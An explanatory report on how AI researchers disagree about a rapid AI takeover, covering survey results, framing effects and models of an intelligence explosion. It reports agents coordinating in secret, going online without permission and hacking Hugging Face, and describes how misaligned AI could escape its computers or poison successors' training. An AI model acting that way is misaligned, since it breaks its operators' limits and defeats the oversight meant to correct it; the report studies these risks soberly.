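# How AI researchers disagree about a rapid AI takeover, and how the way scenarios are told affects their credibility

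## What is a rapid AI takeover, and who disagrees about it?

A rapid AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's affairs, against human wishes, soon after a jump in their abilities. "Soon" means anything from days to a few years, too little time for governments and companies to notice the problem and correct it. Some AI researchers think this could happen within a decade, while others, often at the same companies, think the idea is very unlikely or too vague to assess.

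### The vocabulary

Most of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman, and researchers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better.

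If that loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define this as years of advances happening in months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that each generation of AI build its successor faster and better than the last, resulting in exponential growth. Two people with the same forecast can therefore give different answers when asked whether they expect an intelligence explosion.

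Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The system need not be malicious or conscious, and the term also covers behavior far short of taking over the world. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to take a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

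"Loss of control" is a broader term than "takeover", though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people who use it typically mean takeover by capable, misaligned AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive from active loss of control, following the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because their competitors do or because they have come to trust it. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. A rapid takeover is the active kind. A slow handover might leave humans just as powerless, but regulators and voters would have years to object.

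### Four claims that people run together

A warning that AI will soon kill everyone packs in at least four claims:

1. AI will improve very fast once it does its own research.
2. The systems that come out of this will be misaligned.
3. Misaligned systems could seize control and keep it.
4. Everyone would then die.

Each needs its own argument, and there are real people who accept some and reject others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect superintelligence within a few years and expect it to be powerful enough to neutralise any rival state's defences. What they do not expect is misalignment. They think that whoever builds the system will be able to keep hold of it, and so they worry about which country gets there first. (Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction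 risk, and at the AI firm Conjecture, so theirs is a map drawn by one of the parties.)

Speed also does not lead to loss of control by itself, but Chan and colleagues describe how it could contribute. As people drop out of AI research, they lose the chance and the expertise to spot faults, and a misaligned system could then "poison" the training of its successors or escape the computers that hold it. But they allow that AI might speed up safety research, or become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

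An AI takeover might not kill everyone, or even most people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author calls low-effort and very speculative, concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not all of it. Paul Christiano, who co-created the training technique behind ChatGPT, has published separate odds for takeover and mass death. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover at some point and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 percentage points and other causes for the remaining 9, so his figures imply a roughly 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people.

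Small differences over each claim also multiply. Someone who gives each of the four a probability of 90%, on condition that the ones before it hold, arrives at about 66% for the whole chain. Someone who gives each of them 50% arrives at about 6%. Neither person need be unreasonable about any single step. (The chain covers only the rapid route, of course; a slow takeover would not need the claim about speed.)

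People in the field summarise all this as p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure is a judgement rather than a rate calculated from past cases. Definitions of doom also vary, so lists of these figures combine answers to different questions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines existential risk to include extinction, the durable disempowerment of humanity, and a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* collected figures from people who all took the danger seriously. The figures ranged from 2% to above 90%, with Christiano at 10–20%. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list that puts him at 50%. They introduce its figures as estimates of human extinction from loss of control, but Christiano's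 own breakdown gives only 11% to a takeover in which most people die. The same list puts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%, with a note that his figure includes deliberate misuse by humans.

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the AI industry. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

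Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. According to a book passage on Bookmate, he called it the last invention humanity need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations leave out this condition, which Good discussed only briefly but his successors have examined at length.

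In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave the idea a short timetable. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which argues against him, quotes his premise that once self-improvement passes a critical point, it reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the worry to a wider readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control, that it might take over the world as a means to whatever goal it had, and that catastrophe was likely unless people prepared.

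Mostly specialists discussed this until ChatGPT brought in a wider audience in 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates, followed in April 2025. That September Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis.

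### Who is on which side

MIRI holds the firmest version of the view. Its researcher Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". Scher and Yudkowsky are existential-risk advocates, people who argue in public that the danger calls for drastic action. Some such advocates work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

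The views of engineers who build the models are harder to learn than those of safety researchers like Hubinger, who study how models go wrong, because few of these engineers publish opinions on the subject. Jacob Coxon, an exception, worked on pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with a public warning. His personal impression of these two large companies, as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, is that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have and are racing anyway.

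Academic machine-learning researchers disagree publicly. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is at 0% on the list in Amadori and colleagues. TVW quotes him naming "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger because, he says, all the information people take in will pass through AI. Surveys show that many other researchers are split too.

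Researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions in policing or hiring, raise a different objection. Many of them criticised the 2023 pause letter because they thought speculation was drawing attention away from harms people were already suffering. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) attribute much of this disagreement to different expectations about autonomous agents. Those who fear misaligned AI expect that someone will eventually build agents beyond human control, while the critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disputes over funding, urgency and good faith. The camps also differ in values, since the critics prioritise the people who now bear the heaviest burdens, while the other camp tends to count everyone, including future generations. Yet both camps distrust AI companies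 and support many of the same regulations, and Bristow and colleagues think that describing the debate as two camps is itself harmful because it obscures views that cut across them.

Executives are not united either. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all endorsed slowing down in September 2026, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that no slowdown would happen.

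Some people don't fit neatly into these groups. Hinton is an academic who worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely about the risks. Amodei runs a company that is building the technology, but he signed the extinction statement. He has also written an essay about a flourishing future, which Amadori and colleagues classify under the doctrine that AI will *not* overturn civilisation. The 22 names on Chan and colleagues' paper include Hinton and Bengio, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

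### Why belief turns on the argument and the speaker

We can estimate most dangers from how often they have happened, as insurers do with house fires. Without a direct record, forecasters usually start from the frequency of similar past events, known as a reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looks for reference classes for superhuman AI. As far as Freitas-Groff knew, nobody had tried this before, because superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". The estimate therefore depends on which analogy one finds apt. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told Canadian members of parliament that "nobody has a crystal ball" (openparliament.ca), and AI researchers disagree among themselves about the scenarios.

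Learning more about today's AI systems might not settle much of the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and early 2026. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified the underlying disagreement in each. About 40% of these disagreements were over what causes what, 26% were over forecasts, and 11% were over values. Only 19% were over current facts, although current facts made up nearly 39% of the premises. The study covers only one podcast's guests and relies on language models to sort their arguments, though two human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found little to correct.

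One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that capabilities will arrive gradually, that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and that each person's own AI assistant will screen out hostile AI as a spam filter screens email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require enormously complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that a single failure could be final. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure.

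Listeners who can't check either point judge how plausible the story sounds and whether the person telling it seems competent and honest. In this report, credibility means those two judgements together. It is separate from whether a warning gets attention or moves anyone to act. Both judgements are easy to contest. Guerrero-Saade thinks the companies find doomsday stories tempting because such stories help them recruit. Coxon insists that the fear inside the companies is sincere, but he has also admitted that he needs to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, because specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

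## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

The longest-running survey of AI researchers' views on AI is by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In its fourth and latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power. But when a team at University College London asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the teams asked very different questions.

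### Where the 10% comes from

AI Impacts collected responses to its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. These belonged to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. About 10% (2,052 people) replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

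The main question about catastrophe is what probability respondents put on advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer in 2024 was 10%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

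The median doubled from 5% a year earlier, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People probably answer such questions in round numbers, which would let a few changed minds move the median a long way. If 48 people in 100 say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If three of the rest switch from 5% to 10%, the median is 10%. The mean is therefore a better guide to the shift in opinion, which was small.

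AI Impacts also asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016; short version 2014) reports an earlier poll in which experts gave a 50% chance of a similar milestone by around 2040–2050. That poll used a different sample and definition, but estimates may have moved less over the decade than the AI Impacts surveys alone suggest.

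In the 2024 round, researchers asked when every *occupation* would be automated put the 50% date at 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This is strange, because a machine that does all tasks better and more cheaply should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. If wording can shift the dates this much, it could presumably also affect estimates of the probability of extinction.

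### The people who did not answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and nobody knows what they would have said. Suppose it had invited 1,000 researchers, 100 had replied, and 50 of those had given a probability of 10% or more. The share among everyone invited would be 5% (50 in 1,000) if none of the other 900 would have given so high a figure, and 95% (950 in 1,000) if all of them would have. Neither extreme is at all likely, but we can't tell from the replies alone where the true share lies between them. The ordinary margin of error for 1,489 answers is only about 2.5 percentage points either way, but it assumes a random sample, and people chose whether to answer this survey.

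A reader argued in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) that the 2023 round, to which 15% of those invited replied, was biased towards worry. Many AI researchers seem unconcerned about AI risk, the reader argued, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts replies to critics in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it keeps the topic out of its invitations, pays respondents and sends reminders. These are good precautions, because people can't avoid a topic they don't know about, and payment attracts some who have no strong feelings. But they can't fully prevent the bias, because the survey is now famous enough that some researchers could guess the topic from the sender's name.

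AI Impacts thinks that its survey probably under-represents staff at the companies that build the most capable systems, because these companies publish less and less in the places from which it drew its list. It is unclear in which direction this skews the results. Portfolio cites a separate forecasting panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, but chief executives' views may not represent those of their employees. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made them, says that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

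Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend a discussion of AI and extinction at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question was 50.5%.

Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares this with its own survey, in which 33% of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. Both groups work with AI, but the surveys recruited them and worded their questions differently, so the 23-point gap isn't evidence that experts became more pessimistic between the two surveys.

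### What the wording does

AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by asking researchers about catastrophe in several ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of its survey, with 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. According to the study as quoted by IFLScience, the lowest share came from a question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humans, with extinction as an example of "extremely bad". When researchers were asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, the share was between 41.2% and 51.4%.

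If 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, the median for that version was at least 10%, while the median for the general version that year was 5%. The change in wording moved the median about as much as the year between the two rounds did. Adding a deadline did not move it, and the median was still 5% when AI Impacts asked about the next 100 years. Perhaps researchers think any catastrophe would come within a century, or perhaps many of them had a rough sense of "small but not negligible" and wrote down the same number for both questions.

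Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the scientific society AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about the probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He has a point, because a person who has never thought about the matter must still enter a number, and 0% can feel overconfident. But this cannot explain why a quarter of respondents in 2024 gave 25% or more, which is well above what someone would need to enter to avoid answering 0%.

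In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones.

### Why only 3% call it their main worry

One way around Dietterich's objection is to ask an open question and let researchers raise extinction themselves. The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and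 the effect on jobs (7.1%). Academics and people in industry mentioned existential risk about equally often. Karanam does not give a response rate, so these results may also be skewed by who chose to answer.

The 3.4% figure depends on how the coders defined their categories. A further 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI aligned or under control, 2.0% were about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% were about humans losing their agency. Some of these respondents may well have had a takeover in mind. Even together, the four categories cover at most about 10% of answers, and some answers fell into several categories, since the percentages in the full list add up to about 137%. One respondent, whose answer Karanam files under malicious use, specifically said they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue.

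A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name something else as the main worry, such as misinformation, because it is already happening. Someone might also worry most about problems they can do something about. In principle, all 3,718 people could have believed in a 10% risk of extinction without any of them mentioning it.

The same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents gave a median probability of catastrophe of 10%. They also rated how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserved. According to Portfolio, 83% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals.

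Nevertheless, the UCL result makes it harder to take the 10% at face value. A 10% chance of everyone dying would be worse than almost anything else on the UCL list, so a researcher who fully believed it would probably mention it. Many researchers may intend the figure only as a rough way of acknowledging that they can't rule out catastrophe. The UCL survey is better evidence of what concerns researchers, and the AI Impacts survey of what they will concede when asked.

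### How fast they want AI to develop

AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year. Researchers agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it. In another survey of researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should.

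*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This appears to be the Cybernews survey that Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes in more detail. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews questioned 103 people online who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 39.2% wanted development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

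The first two figures add up to 54.9%. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error with about 100 people would be nearly ten points, so the true figure could well be below half. The survey followed a summer of incidents and a month of public warnings from inside the companies, so opinion may really have changed since 2024. But Cybernews asked what *should* happen rather than what would make someone optimistic, and it asked far fewer people.

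Its respondents also had to pick the greatest risk of the next ten years. The largest share, 37.9%, chose misuse by humans, and 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power. Another 20.4% chose misalignment, several times the share of UCL's respondents who raised existential risk unprompted. The incidents of 2026 may explain part of this difference, but some of it must come from offering people a short list that includes misalignment.

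Researchers are more sceptical about the technical route to human-level AI. The AAAI surveyed 475 of them for a March 2025 report. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In Cybernews' later survey, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Both results are evidence against a takeover by slightly larger versions of today's systems, but they don't show how soon a breakthrough might come or whether AI systems might help to make it.

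### How the figures change in retelling

News reports and campaigners tend to make these results simpler and more frightening. After the 2023 round, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median of widely varying answers, but the article presented it as a shared view and left out disempowerment. IFLScience called the same 5% the mean, although the mean was more than three times as high.

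A researcher at MIRI likewise described the newer 10% as the chance that AI "kills us all". But AI Impacts' question also covers people surviving and permanently losing control, and respondents weren't asked to split their figure between the two outcomes. The difference could be large, as Christiano's separate odds for takeover and mass death show.

News reports can also change an estimate's deadline. The L.A. Times quoted Hubinger's estimate for "within the next decade", but wrote "this decade" in the summary at the top of the article, which cuts the time from ten years to about four.

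People can also confuse different 10% figures. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions Hinton's 10% estimate for human extinction, then a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be horrifying, but that is about one person in 8,000, and a sufficiently bad cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

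### Why the experts differ

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to see whether discussion would reduce their disagreement. The concerned group were experts on the subject, and the sceptical group were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

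The participants debated and worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. They estimated that the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. This is consistent with the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues studied, few of which depended on current facts.

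The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the dispute was over whether such harm could come as soon as this century. With only 22 participants, the study can't show how common either view is, but it does show that careful people can argue at length and still give estimates for this century that differ more than a hundredfold.

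Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), looked at a different explanation, how familiar experts are with AI safety concepts. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

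Advocates could take this to mean that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. It could equally mean that people who are already worried read about AI safety, while those who find the premise silly don't bother. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. The structured debate is some evidence against the first, since its sceptics heard the arguments at length and barely changed their estimates.

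### The question nobody has asked

None of these surveys asked researchers how likely they think a rapid AI takeover is. AI Impacts' main question covers any way that advances in AI might lead to extinction or disempowerment. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can answer 10%, and so can one who expects humans to hand over power gradually over eighty years. AI Impacts asks separately how fast progress will be, but combining the answers would not show how likely researchers think a rapid takeover is. Someone who expects fast progress and gives catastrophe a 10% chance might think it would happen only if progress turned out to be slow, or that it would be caused by people misusing AI.

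Cybernews came closest to asking about a rapid takeover. It asked how plausible it was that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30.4% of respondents called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. But "a major risk" could be much less than a takeover, and people can find something very plausible without thinking it likely. Also, 26.2% of respondents believed that AI could already improve itself, so they may have had existing systems in mind.

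A better method is for forecasters to ask how likely an outcome is if AI progress is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if progress is rapid. The institute has also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. However, a question based on deaths could miss a takeover that left most people alive.

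The largest surveys are also getting old. AI Impacts' respondents answered nineteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody has asked a sample that large the same question since.

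## Could AI capabilities rise fast enough for a sudden takeover?

A rapid takeover depends on AI improving very fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They concluded that it does not. However, they think the effect is getting stronger, and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, that they "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration. (A system with enormous abilities would still have to turn them into power over the world, which is a separate question.)

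### One project or the whole economy?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog they both wrote for. They mainly disagreed about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, through recursive self-improvement, which he compared to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly fewer than one further split on average, but grows without outside help if each causes slightly more than one. He also pointed to human evolution. Humans reached the Moon with brains that are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts.

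Hanson thought growth comes from many small innovations that people sell, copy and combine. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help it make better tools so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. His nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped his laboratory's tools would make it better and better at building tools. The tools spread around the world, but the laboratory never got far ahead of everyone else.

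Events since then don't clearly favour either man. Modern AI came from companies with thousands of staff and huge computing budgets, and their rivals have stayed fairly close behind, much as Hanson would have expected. But he also expected progress to depend on accumulating many separate pieces of know-how, whereas companies now use one general training method to build systems that write, program and do mathematics.

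In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that the key issue was the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence you get by using intelligence to produce it. This improved on arguing about chimpanzees, because researchers can at least try to measure returns.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* suggested a way to settle the matter. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

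"Slow" is misleading here, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could still be fast enough for a rapid takeover. At 3% annual growth, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. With so many companies looking for profitable improvements, he doubts that a single project will stumble on a huge one that everyone else has missed. In written conversations in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late, so a system might be able to kill everyone before economic output had doubled even once.

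Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for near-term events on which their predictions differed, but found few. One was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which Christiano gave about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this kind of question, but a result in mathematics is weak evidence of how quickly AI could improve itself.

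Christiano has since become more worried. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He could believe this without having changed his mind about takeoff, since smooth progress can still be very fast.

### How the loop could speed up or fizzle

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson model the feedback loop. They assume that AI systems do all AI software research while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

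Which effect wins depends on a number they call *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. (They count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.)

Suppose *r* is 2. One doubling of software then requires half a doubling of total research, which means multiplying the total by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The total grows by this factor every time, so each doubling of software takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes only 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long. For any value of *r*, the general rule is:

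time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1, the multiplier is 1 and the doublings come at a steady pace. They come faster and faster if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
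| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth doubling | 14.6 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Time for ten doublings | about 27 years | 5 years | just under 20 months |

Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better. At *r* = 2, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months. Nobody expects that to happen. Eth and Davidson think *r* would fall as software approached physical limits, but they don't know how far away those limits are.

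Six months is a cautious starting point because it is roughly how long Eth and Davidson think AI software takes to double in efficiency with human researchers. They expect full automation to cut this to a month or two, since a company with enough chips to train a leading system could soon run millions of copies of it. If the first doubling took one month, the whole series at *r* = 2 would take less than three and a half months. Even at *r* = 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year before slowing down. They consider that roughly comparable to the yearly progress of today's best systems, so a loop that eventually dies out could still be alarming for the first year.

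### Which value of r is right?

We can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster, which would put *r* above 1 and lead to an explosion.

The evidence for this is quite weak. One estimate they use is that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Another, based on the cost of running a model, gives 3.6 months but partly reflects cheaper hardware. They settled on six months as a compromise. They also cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of algorithm families had barely improved in decades. AI has not stalled like that so far, but the study shows that software can run out of easy improvements.

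The model assumes a fixed number of chips, which makes an explosion look less likely than it is, because companies would presumably keep buying more. Eth and Davidson also assume that ten researchers can do in one month what one can do in ten, although people who work in parallel tend to duplicate effort and wait for one another. Allowing for this would bring both the explosions and the fizzles closer to steady growth. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden account for these losses, as well as the initial boost from automation and the distance to the limits of software. Both papers are about what happens once AI can do every research task, not when it will be able to.

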